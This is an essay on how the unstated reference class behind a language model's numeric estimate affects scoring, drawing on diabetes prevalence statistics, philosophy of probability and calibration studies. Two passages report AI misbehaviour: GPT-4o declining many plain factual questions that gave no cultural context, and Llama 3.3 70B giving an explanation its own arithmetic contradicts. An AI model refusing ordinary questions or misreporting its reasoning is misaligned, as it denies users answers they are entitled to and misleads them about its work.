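# The unstated reference class behind a language model's estimate

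## Why an estimate needs a reference class

A reference class is the set of cases from which a frequency or average is calculated. A figure such as "one in nine" or "14%" always describes a reference class, and it can be right for one class and wrong for another. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give such figures, often in reply to questions that don't specify the class.

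Anyone who answers the question "What share of adults have diabetes?" has to choose a country, a year and a minimum age, and decide whether to count people who don't know they have the disease. Health bodies make these choices differently, and their headline figures range from about 11% to about 16%.

### The official figures

According to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Diabetes* (2026), 14% of people aged 18 and over worldwide had diabetes in 2022. The International Diabetes Federation (IDF), an umbrella body for national diabetes associations, estimates that 11.11% of the world's adults aged 20 to 79 had diabetes in 2024 (Genitsaridi, Salpea and colleagues, *11th edition of the IDF Diabetes Atlas*, 2026).

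The National Center for Health Statistics runs a US survey that combines home interviews with blood tests. Using data from August 2021 to August 2023, *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) estimated that 15.8% of adults aged 20 and over had diabetes and that 11.3% had been diagnosed with it. The center's parent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), still lists both figures on its summary page, *Diabetes*.

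| Place | Ages | Year | Cases counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 18 and over | 2022 | Total | 14% | WHO |
| World | 20–79 | 2024 | Total | 11.1% | Genitsaridi and colleagues |
| United States | 20 and over | 2021–2023 | Total | 15.8% | Gwira and colleagues |
| United States | 20 and over | 2021–2023 | Diagnosed | 11.3% | Gwira and colleagues |

The American survey counts people as diagnosed if they say a doctor or other health professional has ever told them they had diabetes, other than during pregnancy. The total also includes people who report no diagnosis but whose blood tests show a fasting glucose of at least 126 milligrams per decilitre or an HbA1c (which reflects average blood sugar over recent months) of at least 6.5%. The 4.5-point difference between the two American rows therefore represents people who have diabetes and do not know it. The undiagnosed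 share is larger worldwide. According to the International Diabetes Federation's *IDF Atlas 11th Edition 2025 Global Factsheet* (2025), 43% of adults with diabetes are undiagnosed, which implies that only about 6% of the world's adults have a diagnosis.

Each row still leaves finer choices, such as whether to adjust for age and which survey to use. Diabetes becomes much more common with age, from 3.6% of Americans aged 20 to 39 to 27.3% of those aged 60 and over, so statisticians reweight the age groups to match a standard population when they compare decades or countries. Gwira and colleagues use the younger US population of 2000 as their standard, which lowers total diabetes from 15.8% to 14.3% and diagnosed diabetes from 11.3% to 10.1%. The International Diabetes Federation lists the United States at 13.7% after a similar adjustment, although the counts printed beside that figure (38.5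 million out of 245.5 million adults) work out to 15.7%. The CDC reported that a second American survey, which relies on interviews alone, put diagnosed diabetes at 9.6% of adults aged 18 and over in 2022. Including 18- and 19-year-olds can explain only a little of the gap between that figure and 11.3%.

WHO's figure of 828 million adults with diabetes in 2022 is higher than the International Diabetes Federation's 589 million for 2024, even though it is older. WHO's figure comes from Zhou, Rayner and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide trends in diabetes prevalence and treatment from 1990 to 2022*, who pooled 1,108 studies and counted anyone with raised fasting glucose, raised HbA1c or a prescription for diabetes medicine. They attribute their higher result partly to this counting rule, because most earlier work relied on a single blood measure and so missed people who cross only the other threshold.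 Such people are especially common in South Asia. Zhou and colleagues count 212 million adults with diabetes in India in 2022, while the Federation counts 89.8 million in 2024, and this gap accounts for about half of the difference between the world totals. The two teams also drew on different studies, so they disagree partly about the facts and not only about the definition. Two official figures can differ because they describe different things or because one of them is mistaken, and it takes some investigation to tell which.

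### What an answer of 11% leaves open

If a model replies "11%", the answer matches both the IDF's figure for the world, which includes diagnosed and undiagnosed cases, and the American figure for diagnosed cases alone. These differ by 0.2 percentage points, and both round to 11%. This is a *collision*, meaning that two classes have the same correct answer. A reply of "14%" is more ambiguous, because WHO's world figure, the age-adjusted American total of 14.3% and the IDF's adjusted American figure of 13.7% all round to it.

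A match is also weaker evidence when there are many figures to match. The IDF's country table runs from 1.5% in Zimbabwe to 31.4% in Pakistan, and almost any number in between is close to some country's figure. The model may have drawn on the American survey or the world atlas, or it may have blended several imprecisely recalled figures and reached 11 by chance.

The *reference class* is the set of cases whose frequency or average an estimate is based on or checked against. The *target population* is the set of cases the question is about, whether or not the question names it. A health planner in Ohio who asks about "adults" presumably means American adults. If the model answers with the world figure, its reference class differs from the planner's target population, and the mismatch goes unnoticed. The choice between diagnosed and total cases changes what one counts among the same people.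 Because this also changes the correct answer, "reference class" here covers the measure as well as the people.

A question is *underspecified* when its correct answer depends on something it does not state. Each answer that is correct under an admissible reading of the question is a *candidate truth*. The American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes* reports that 12% of Americans of all ages have diabetes. A model might well have learned this figure, but it is not a candidate truth for a question about adults, because a reading that includes children is not admissible. Philosophers of probability have long disputed how to choose among the admissible reference classes, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that none of the main accounts of what probability is avoids the problem.

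### How a model gives a number, and in what form

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then selects either the most likely token or a random one weighted by those probabilities. The "11" in a reply is produced this way. A model that writes out its reasoning first may name a survey or a country, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

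A person can ask for an estimate in several forms. A *point estimate* is a single number, such as "11%". An *interval* is a range with a level of confidence, such as "I am 90% sure that it lies between 9% and 13%." A *distribution* spreads probability over all the possible values. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for distributions, because a point estimate shows how close the model came but not whether its uncertainty was appropriate. The models chose a family of curves and set its parameters. For a share such as diabetes prevalence, the natural family is the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 89 has a mean of 11% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

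One can also read the token probabilities directly instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) told a model to reply with an integer only, took the probabilities of its most likely first tokens, and rescaled them to sum to one. If this method gave substantial weight to 11 and 16 on the diabetes question, and little to anything between, that would suggest the model had not settled on one reference class. A single Beta curve cannot have two separate peaks inside its range, so it poorly represents the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know whether the question is about the world or America. The curve either sits on one of the two figures or spreads over both, putting much of its weight on values such as 13% that neither reading supports.

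### Calibration and coverage

*Calibration* is agreement between the confidence a forecaster states and how often the forecasts prove right over a given set of cases. For intervals the usual measure is *coverage*, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. Say a model answers ten questions and attaches a 90% interval to each. If nine of the ten intervals contain the truth, coverage is 90% and agrees with the stated level. If only six do, the intervals were probably too narrow, and the model overconfident. (Ten questions are too few to settle much: a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still catch eight or fewer about one time in four.)

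To count hits, the scorer needs a true value for each question, and therefore a reference class for each. Suppose nine of the ten intervals contain the right value for the class the model used, but for three of those nine the scorer's answer key holds the value for some other class, and that value falls outside the interval. The tally drops to six out of ten, the same score an overconfident model could get, although the model's answers haven't changed. This can easily happen with the diabetes question, where an interval of 10% to 12% contains the IDF's world figure and the American figure for diagnosed cases but misses both WHO's figure and the American total.

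Official estimates have the same limitation. Genitsaridi and colleagues give a 95% uncertainty interval of 11.05% to 11.17% for their world figure, and WHO's 14% is far outside it. The interval reflects only the uncertainty under one set of definitions and data, so it doesn't cover the results another body would get by counting differently.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose now that the person asking wanted the American total, so that the answer key holds 15.8%, and that three models reply.

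One answer is 22%. That is close to the IDF's figure for Egypt, but nothing in the question points to Egypt, so it makes sense to judge the answer wrong.

Another forecaster answers 15%, with a 90% interval of 14.8% to 15.2%. The estimate is good, but the interval is too narrow. A single miss is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss one time in ten. It takes many questions to tell whether a forecaster is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

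The last model answers 11.3%, which is exactly right for diagnosed cases in the same country over the same period. Scored against the key, it is off by 4.5 points, not much less than the 6.2-point error of the model that answered 22% and was simply wrong. This is a *class mismatch*, in which an estimate that is right for one class is scored against another. Adding the word "diagnosed" or "total" to the question would probably fix the mismatch, but it would not help the model that answered 22%.

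Most bad estimates should not be attributed to a mismatch between reference classes. The questions in *OpenEstimate* state the population, sometimes in great detail (one example asks for the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood), which leaves much less room for a mismatch. Yet Renda and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had average errors at least as large as those of an estimate from five cases drawn at random from the same population. Models can also be overconfident without a mismatch. Epstein and colleagues asked three small commercial models questions that required only the right power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% confidence intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. At that level of precision, 11% and 15.8% count as the same answer, so confusion between neighbouring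 classes can hardly account for such a large shortfall. Both teams worked in 2025 with models that have since been replaced, so the percentages will have changed, but the results still show that these faults can occur without any mismatch.

Class mismatch does occur, but people can also use it to excuse a poor estimate, because the official diabetes tables are long enough to search afterwards for a figure that fits. This leaves two questions. The first is how to identify the class a model's estimate belongs to when the model has not stated it and several classes may share a value. Audits have begun to test which countries and measures models assume by default. The second is how to judge the estimate when more than one class remains plausible. We need to decide whether matching the true value for any one of those classes is enough to count as right, and how wide an interval should be when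 part of the uncertainty is about what the question meant.

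## Rules for choosing a reference class

Most writing on reference classes starts from an individual case. For example, an insurer knows how often houses burn down and wants the probability that one particular house will do so next year. A University of Kent blog post on the philosophy of medicine lists some classes the insurer could use: houses in the UK, brick houses, houses with blue front doors, and brick houses in London with blue front doors. The house may belong to all of them, and each may have a different fire rate. John Venn discussed this problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), and Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known answer in *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

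Someone who asks what share of adults have diabetes is asking about a population rather than a particular person. The rules for individuals still matter, because an estimator rarely has a figure for the exact population in question and must use one from a class that contains or resembles it.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. The philosopher Paul Thorn restates it as two principles (Thorn (2012), in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*):

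- *Direct inference.* If a share r of the class R has the property T, and the individual c belongs to R, that is a reason to believe that c has T with probability r.
- *Subset defeat.* The reason lapses if c also belongs to a narrower class within R, and one knows that the share there is not r.

Suppose that 40% of dogs and 70% of dachshunds live at least twelve years, and that Flint, the neighbour's dog, is a dachshund. Both figures support a direct inference about him, but dachshunds are a subset of dogs, so subset defeat rules out the 40% figure and leaves 70%. By the same rule, the health planner in Ohio should prefer the American diabetes rate to the world rate.

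The advice does not apply when neither class contains the other. Thorn imagines that we have no figures for dachshunds, but know that 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years. A dachshund belongs to both classes, and some boarhounds are large. Reichenbach thought we should make no judgement in such a case until we have figures for the overlap.

Later philosophers have tried to do better. Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng conclude that the probability lies somewhere between the two rates. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues for a single number. He forms pairs of animals, one from each class, and keeps only the pairs in which both live to twelve or neither does. Flint paired with himself is one of these pairs. The collection of pairs is more specific than either class, so Thorn gives its rate priority. If the rates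 in the two classes are r₁ and r₂, the share of these pairs that live to twelve is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

| Rates in the two classes | Reichenbach | Kyburg and Teng | Thorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | No judgement | 40% to 60% | 50% |
| 40% and 70% | No judgement | 40% to 70% | 61% |
| 50% and 70% | No judgement | 50% to 70% | 70% |
| 60% and 70% | No judgement | 60% to 70% | 78% |

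For rates of 60% and 70%, Thorn's answer is higher than both. He reasons that two separate signs of a long life should count for more together than either does alone. That is plausible for dogs, but the formula does badly with uncommon conditions. If a person belongs to two overlapping groups with diabetes rates of 11% and 16%, both close to the adult average, the formula gives about 2%. It treats any rate below 50% as evidence against the disease, as if half of all people had it.

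John Pollock's formula avoids this by including the property's overall rate, u:

r₁r₂(1 − u) / (u(1 − r₁ − r₂) + r₁r₂).

With u at 14%, the same person's probability is about 13%, which is much more sensible. (With u at 50%, the two formulas agree.) But Pollock meant u to be the rate among all objects, and Thorn argues that this leads to absurd results. If the rate is 50% in each class and 1% among all objects, the formula gives 99%. One could measure u among adults instead, but that means choosing another reference class.

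### Classes of one and rigged classes

The narrowest class that Flint belongs to contains only Flint. Its rate is 100% if he lives to twelve and 0% if he doesn't, so we know it isn't 70% even though we don't know which it is. Read literally, subset defeat therefore cancels the inference from dachshunds, and would cancel nearly every other direct inference in the same way.

Kyburg pointed out in 1961 that one can also construct a class to get the answer one wants. Suppose there are only 100 dachshunds, of which 30 will die before they are twelve, and take the class of those 30 and Flint. If Flint is one of the 30, the rate of survival to twelve is 0 out of 30. Otherwise it is 1 out of 31. Either way we know the rate quite precisely, and the class is narrower than that of all dachshunds, so if we followed Reichenbach's advice we would conclude that Flint will almost certainly die before twelve.

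Wesley Salmon proposed in 1971 that one should use the broadest *homogeneous* class, meaning one that no relevant property divides into parts with different rates. Under this rule, houses with blue front doors don't need their own class if door colour makes no difference to fires. But few classes are homogeneous. Among American adults, for example, diabetes is much more common in older people, and one could divide each age group again by weight or family history. Someone who keeps dividing until no property makes a difference may end up with classes in which everyone has the disease or no one does.

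In practice people settle for reference classes that are not homogeneous. The Kent post describes British guidance from 2011 on high blood pressure, which bases the first choice of drug on whether the patient is over 55 and whether the patient is black and of African or Caribbean family origin. Neither age nor ethnicity defines a homogeneous class, but doctors have to choose a drug.

### Kyburg's intervals and Thorn's amendment

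Kyburg dealt with the class of one by stating every rate as an interval. If the broad class's interval lies inside the narrow class's, we can use the broad class's interval, which is more precise. Otherwise, the narrow class takes precedence. For example, if 25% of Californians have a degree, and we know only that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians do, we can use 25% for a southern Californian. The class containing only Flint has an interval of 0% to 100%, which contains every other interval, so it never takes precedence over a broader class.

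Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, describes a computer program that applies Kyburg's rules and illustrates them with the chance that the New York Mets win a particular baseball game:

| Broad class | Competing class | Figure to use |
|---|---|---|
| Home games: 30–50% | Home games with a certain pitcher and batter: 0–100% | 30–50% |
| Home games: 40–80% | Home games with a certain pitcher and batter: 10–60% | 10–60% |
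| Home games: 40–80% | All games with a certain batter: 30–70% | Neither |

In the middle row, the narrow class prevails even though its figure is vaguer, because only one of the two intervals includes rates between 60% and 80%. In the bottom row, neither class contains the other, so one has to look for another class. Loui's program could combine such classes with the formula that Thorn later defended. Loui compares using the formula to assuming that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which is a substantial assumption when nobody has data on the overlap.

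Thorn uses an urn to show that Kyburg's rule still permits some bad inferences. Suppose that 51% of all the balls in ACME's urns are red, and we know that a certain ball is in an ACME urn with exactly 100 balls. If we know nothing else, the probability that it is red is 51%. Someone then inspects the urn under a light that reveals only which balls are white, and counts 49 white balls. At most 51 balls can be red, so the interval for this urn is 0% to 51%. Kyburg's rule still permits the company-wide figure of 51% because it lies within that interval, at the upper edge. But if there is any chance that one of the other 51 balls is not red, the probability must be lower than 51%.

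Thorn's amendment is to check whether we know anything about the narrow class that we wouldn't know about an arbitrary subset of the same size. If we drew 100 balls at random from ACME's whole stock, the chance of getting more than 51 red ones would be a little under half. For the urn we inspected, the chance is zero, so we know something special about this urn and can no longer apply the company-wide figure to it. We know nothing special about the class containing only Flint. Any class of one dachshund has a rate of either 0% or 100%, and Flint's has the same 70% chance of being 100% as any other, so we can still apply the 70% rate for dachshunds to Flint.

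The same idea excludes rigged classes. Direct inference assumes that, as far as we know, the individual doesn't differ in any relevant way from the other members of the class. In the rigged class, we know that every dachshund except Flint dies young, so we know of a relevant difference. Thorn adapts another example from Pollock. At least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 82% of the animals that are birds or sea tortoises can fly. Someone who knew nothing about whether tortoises fly might conclude that Herman, a sea tortoise, probably can. Thorn rules out this inference because we know more about the birds in the combined class than we would about an arbitrary group of that size.

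The amendment rules out bad inferences but doesn't always supply a good one. After the inspection, Thorn's rules let us conclude only that the probability is between 0% and 51%.

### Does every account of probability face the problem?

All these rules treat probabilities as frequencies in classes, so it is natural to think that a different account of probability would avoid the trouble. Hájek argues that it wouldn't. His argument runs roughly as follows:

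1. A useful account of probability gives a particular case a definite number that people have reason to act on.
2. To arrive at the number, one has to describe the case in some way.
3. Many descriptions of the case are correct, and they lead to different numbers.
4. Nothing in the account makes one of these descriptions the right one.
5. The case therefore has no single probability, only a probability relative to each description.
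6. An account can avoid this by not tying its numbers to any description, but then it is unclear why the numbers should guide anyone.

On the *classical* account, a probability is the number of favourable possibilities divided by the number of equally likely ones, so the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

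The *logical* account defines probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Hájek uses Venn's example of John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and considers the probability that he will live to 61. Smith's age and nationality support one probability, and adding his tuberculosis supports another. A rule to use all the evidence can still give different probabilities, because people have different evidence and the result also depends on the language in which they express it.

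Propensity theorists hold that a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. That tendency may differ depending on whether the set-up is described as "a toss of this coin" or "a toss of this coin with this much spin". Including the entire state of the world would settle which description to use, but that state never recurs, so no one could measure its tendency.

*Subjectivists* treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Strict subjectivists require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. They need no reference class, but they have to accept 5% and 95% as equally permissible beliefs about John Smith, which is the weakness described in step 6. Others add that beliefs should match known frequencies, so they have to decide which frequencies to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* applies this to a doctor who thinks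 a patient has a 10% chance of a stroke within five years.

Step 4 is the easiest to dispute. A Bayesian, who revises probabilities by conditioning on evidence, can reply that the right description is everything one knows. This singles out one description, but usually no one has statistics for it. In Loui's example, a Mets home game has a certain pitcher and batter, and perhaps only one such game has ever taken place. The Bayesian still has to choose which past games to learn from, and Loui regards any method for making that choice as an answer to the reference class problem.

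Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are basic. John Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50, and another given some other description, but neither is his unconditional probability. On this view, we don't need to find the one true class, though we still need to decide which conditional probability to act on.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a *prediction method* with two parts. Someone constructs an *abstraction* x, which keeps some facts about the situation and ignores the rest, then applies a *predictor* p, a function that turns x into a number p(x, A) for the event A. Even the odds in roulette depend on an abstraction that leaves out how the wheel and ball are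 moving. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that made better predictions than those odds and used it in casinos.

Höltgen's medical example is Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted patients differently could have given her another number, and on Höltgen's account neither would be her true risk. Choosing a reference class does not settle the probability either, though Hájek's proposal might suggest that it does. Two mortality tables can give different figures for the same class, such as Englishmen aged 50 with tuberculosis.

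Höltgen recommends choosing a method that one expects to be calibrated on the cases one cares about, meaning that its predictions add up to the number of events that occur. This is a good answer to anyone looking for the one true class, but one still has to decide which group matters. If the risk is 80% in one half of the women with the mutation and 94% in the other, a prediction of 87% for everyone is calibrated for the whole group but wrong for each half. Höltgen also accepts that someone who makes only a few serious decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, can't count on calibration over so few. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, similarly find that the problem shrinks over many predictions but remains for a single individual.

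### Bias, variance and model selection

Statisticians compare reference classes by how much error each is likely to cause. *Bias* is the difference between the true rate in the class one uses and the rate one wants to estimate. *Variance* measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. A narrower class usually has less bias because its members are more like the target, but more variance because it has fewer members.

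Suppose 20% of the adults in one Ohio county have diabetes, and an estimator who doesn't know this can use either the national rate of 15.8% or a random sample from the county. The national rate is off by 4.2 points. With a sample of 50 people, the typical error (the standard deviation of the estimate) is 5.7 points, so the national rate is better. With 200 people, the typical error falls to 2.8 points, so the county sample is better. The two are about equal at 90 people. The best class therefore depends on how much data the estimator has, as well as on what the classes are like.

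In practice the estimator can't do this calculation, because it requires the county's true rate. Statisticians have developed *model selection* criteria for comparing models without knowing the truth. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposes that courts use these criteria to choose reference classes. In one of his examples, a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her prior risk look low, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes. Cheng likens an overly narrow class to an *overfitted* model, which follows random noise in the data, and an overly broad class to an underfitted model, which misses real differences.

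The main criterion Cheng discusses is Akaike's, usually written as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting model. Lower scores are better. Splitting a class in two means estimating two rates instead of one, so it improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1. Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another have a disease. Splitting them raises ln L by about 2.0 if each group has 100 people, so separate classes score better, but by only about 0.8 if each has 40, so pooling them scores better.

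Cheng accepts that no one knows how to find the best possible model. He argues that courts don't need to, because they only have to decide which party's proposed class is better. A person estimating a diabetes rate has no opposing parties to narrow the options, so his argument doesn't directly apply.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, calls Cheng's approach workable but doubts that Akaike's criterion is the right tool. The criterion favours models with few parameters, and Franklin thinks such models predict well mainly because they are smooth, meaning their predictions change little between similar cases. Smoothing methods achieve this without limiting the number of parameters. Franklin would first find the features correlated with the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all of them.

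That class is often too small or even empty, and Franklin has no general remedy. He quotes an old example about Jones, a Texan philosopher, in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. He considers the problem "unsolved" when there are no data on Texan philosophers. Thorn's formula would give 50%, but that estimate is hardly reliable, since the true rate among Texan philosophers could be almost anything.

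### United States v. Shonubi

Franklin and Cheng both discuss a sentencing case in which the choice of class affected how long a man would spend in prison. Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen living in the United States, landed at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York on December 10, 1991. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing a total of 427.4 grams of heroin, and there was considerable evidence that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips (*Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*). His sentence depended on the total weight from all the trips, and no one had weighed what he carried on the earlier ones.

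Judge Jack Weinstein first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight trips to get 3,419.2 grams. That put the offence at level 34 of the federal sentencing guidelines, with a range of 151 to 188 months, according to the 1993 appeal opinion on Justia. Weinstein chose 151 months. His reference class was Shonubi's own trips, which is about as narrow as a useful class can be, but he had data from only one of them, so he couldn't tell how much the loads varied.

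The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated the sentence. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* reports that Weinstein then defended his method and imposed the same sentence again in 1995. According to Franklin, the new estimate came from the average amounts found on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. This class supplies far more data, but it may well be biased. Everyone in it was caught, whereas Shonubi got through on his earlier trips. If customs officers are more likely to catch people carrying larger loads, the average is too high for the trips they missed. A beginner may also swallow fewer balloons than an experienced smuggler.

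Shonubi's day job was collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge, and Franklin asks why the court shouldn't have used toll collectors as the class. He answers that we already have good reason to think being a drug courier is relevant to the weight of the drugs and being a toll collector isn't. This is sensible, but it relies on background knowledge, not a formula. Model selection couldn't have settled the question of bias either, because it could only show what best predicts the weight of seized loads, and there were no data on loads that got through.

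In 1997 the Second Circuit vacated the sentence a second time. It held in *United States v. O Shonubi* that the record lacked the "specific evidence" needed to punish Shonubi for more than the 427.4 grams, and directed Weinstein to base the sentence on that amount. Weinstein then reduced the sentence (Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997)). That amount underestimates the total if Shonubi carried any heroin on an earlier trip, but the court was applying a standard of proof, and an average from other people's trips didn't meet it, however carefully the judge chose those people.

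### The classes that remain

Under these rules, the health planner in Ohio can discard the world figures, because the American figures describe a narrower population that includes hers. She can use a county survey only if it is large enough, and she can discard any class that someone assembled to produce a particular answer.

A rule for choosing a class of people doesn't settle whether the planner should count diagnosed cases or all cases. Direct inference starts from a fixed property T, and "has diabetes" and "has a diagnosis of diabetes" are different properties. Similarly, someone making a rain forecast has to decide how much rain counts as rain, and Höltgen treats this decision as separate from the choice of prediction method and dependent on value judgements. The planner probably wants the diagnosed rate if she is budgeting for medicines, but she also needs the total if she is planning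 a screening programme.

A language model that receives only the words "What share of adults have diabetes?" can't use subset defeat to prefer the American rate, because that requires knowing that the question concerns Americans. If it takes the question to be about the world, it still has to choose between WHO's figure and the International Diabetes Federation's. One could use model selection to compare these readings, but only with data on what people who ask the question usually mean. Without such data, more than one class remains reasonable, and whether the model may then leave its choice unstated is a separate question.

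## What it means for a model to use a class without saying so

Suppose a language model answers "16%" when someone asks what share of adults have diabetes. A reader who recognises the American total might say that the model used American adults as its reference class. That could mean any of four things:

- *Match.* Over a range of questions, the model's answers are close to the correct values for the class.
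- *Naming.* Adding the class to the question leaves the answer unchanged, while adding another class changes it.
- *Mechanism.* Something inside the model represents the class, and the answer depends on it.
- *Self-report.* The model says it used the class.

### How the four definitions come apart

All four often agree, but each can hold when the others fail. This table uses imaginary models and real official values.

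| Definition that holds | Class | Official value | Answer with no class named | Answer with this class named | Class the model says it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | World | 11.1% | 11% | 14% | United States |
| Naming | Zimbabwe | 1.5% | 12% | 12% | World |
| Mechanism | United States | 15.8% | 13% | 16% | World |
| Self-report | World | 11.1% | 16% | 11% | World |

The first model learned the sentence "11% of adults have diabetes" from a leaflet that mentioned no place, and it repeats it. If it learned its other health statistics from similar leaflets, its answers will keep matching world figures. But if the question includes "worldwide", the model answers with WHO's 14% instead.

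The model in the Zimbabwe row has no figure for that country, so it gives its default answer of 12% whether or not the question mentions Zimbabwe. It does have a figure for Pakistan, and naming Pakistan changes the answer to 31%. Taken literally, the naming definition implies that this model used Zimbabwe as its reference class, which is absurd. Naming more countries would expose the problem, because the model would also answer 12% for every other country it has no figure for.

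In the third case, associations with America raise the answer from 9% to 13%, and removing them would lower it again. Naming the United States still raises the answer from 13% to 16%. The last model gives the American total and then wrongly attributes it to a world atlas.

Experiments on real models show similar gaps. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o called pumpkins orange when asked in Japanese, though pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered green when the question mentioned Japan. They then gave seven models questions with an American and a local answer, such as which of two names is more common "here". Models usually chose the local answer more often when an English prompt began with, for example, "I live in Turkey" than when the whole question was in Turkish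 with no country named. The gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 model. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, removed much of the gap, so a question that mentions dollars may already partly indicate a reference class.

Adding "I live in the United States" to an English question changed the models' answers, which shouldn't have happened if they already treated every question as American unless told otherwise. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that an English prompt alone doesn't identify the country because English is so widely used. Refusals may explain part of the effect for GPT-4o, which declined 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the questions gave no cultural context.

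The same team tested for a mechanism inside Gemma 2 9B. They averaged its internal states over a set of questions with, for example, a cultural context, subtracted the average over the same questions without it, and added the difference to the model's internal states while it answered new questions. The answers moved towards the chosen culture even though the prompt never named it. A difference calculated from questions about people's names also worked on questions about their cities. This shows that a representation of a culture can influence an answer, but not that it does so without intervention.

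Finding information about a class inside a model is weaker evidence that the model uses the class. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, trained a simple linear model on the internal states of open language models. The linear model estimated statistics such as county unemployment more accurately than the language models' written answers did. Information about a county can therefore be present in a model but have little influence on its answer.

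Self-reports are easy to collect but can be wrong. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff, separately for surgical and other wards. Answering an open question about a worker called Sam, the model said anxiety had the highest rate. It then calculated overall rates of 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, so its first explanation was false by its own arithmetic. A model that names its reference class after giving a number could make the same kind of mistake. Asking may also change what is being measured. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that requesting a numerical self-report typically cut the spread of readings taken from inside the model to about a fifth.

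### Reading a question and borrowing evidence

If someone in Peru asks what share of adults have diabetes and a model answers 16%, the model may have read the question as about American adults. Or it may have read it as about Peruvian adults and, having no good figure for Peru, used American data as evidence. The reference class is American adults in both cases, but the target population is different, and so is the correct answer.

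If the question says "adults in Peru", only the second route is legitimate, and one should score the 16% against the Peruvian figure, even if it is right for Americans. Borrowing the American figure may still have been sensible. The estimator in Ohio did better with the national rate than with a small county sample, and a foreign rate may likewise be better than nothing. But the interval should be wider than it would be for Americans, to allow for the difference between the two countries.

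The naming definition only partly separates these routes. Suppose the original question named no country. If the model treated it as a question about the United States but has a separate figure for Peru, adding "in Peru" will change the answer. If the model has only American data, the answer will stay at 16% whether we add "in Peru" or "in the United States". We then know the model gives the same estimate for both countries, but not which one it took the original question to be about.

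Many real estimates fall somewhere in between. A model could start from the American rate and lower it because Peru's population is younger. Almost any estimate for today's adults also has to rely on surveys from earlier years. In such cases, "the model used American data from 2021 to 2023" describes the model's evidence, and it would be misleading to say that the model misread the question.

### Medians and stock answers

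A model can also give an unexpected number while using the expected class, for example by reporting a different summary of the same information. If a model gives 60% probability to a diabetes rate of 11% and 40% to a rate of 16%, its median is 11% and its mean is 13%. The median income for all Americans is likewise lower than the mean, so a low income estimate doesn't necessarily mean the model used a poorer group.

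The estimate might instead reflect how often people write about something. Plane crashes get far more coverage than most causes of death, so a model trained on news reports might overestimate their share of deaths. It could do this without using any class of deaths.

Models also have stock answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word examples of categories such as fruit. On average, 69% of the models gave the most common answer, compared with 36% of first responses in an older study of American students. Orange was the first answer of 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. If ten models all say that 11% of adults have diabetes, they may be giving the same stock answer rather than interpreting the question the same way.

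In the same census, 30% of the models said diamond when asked for "a gemstone", and 88% did when asked for "a precious stone". The two phrases describe nearly the same set of things. This is a reason for caution about the naming definition, because an answer can change a great deal when the wording changes but the class barely does.

### Drift towards an ideal

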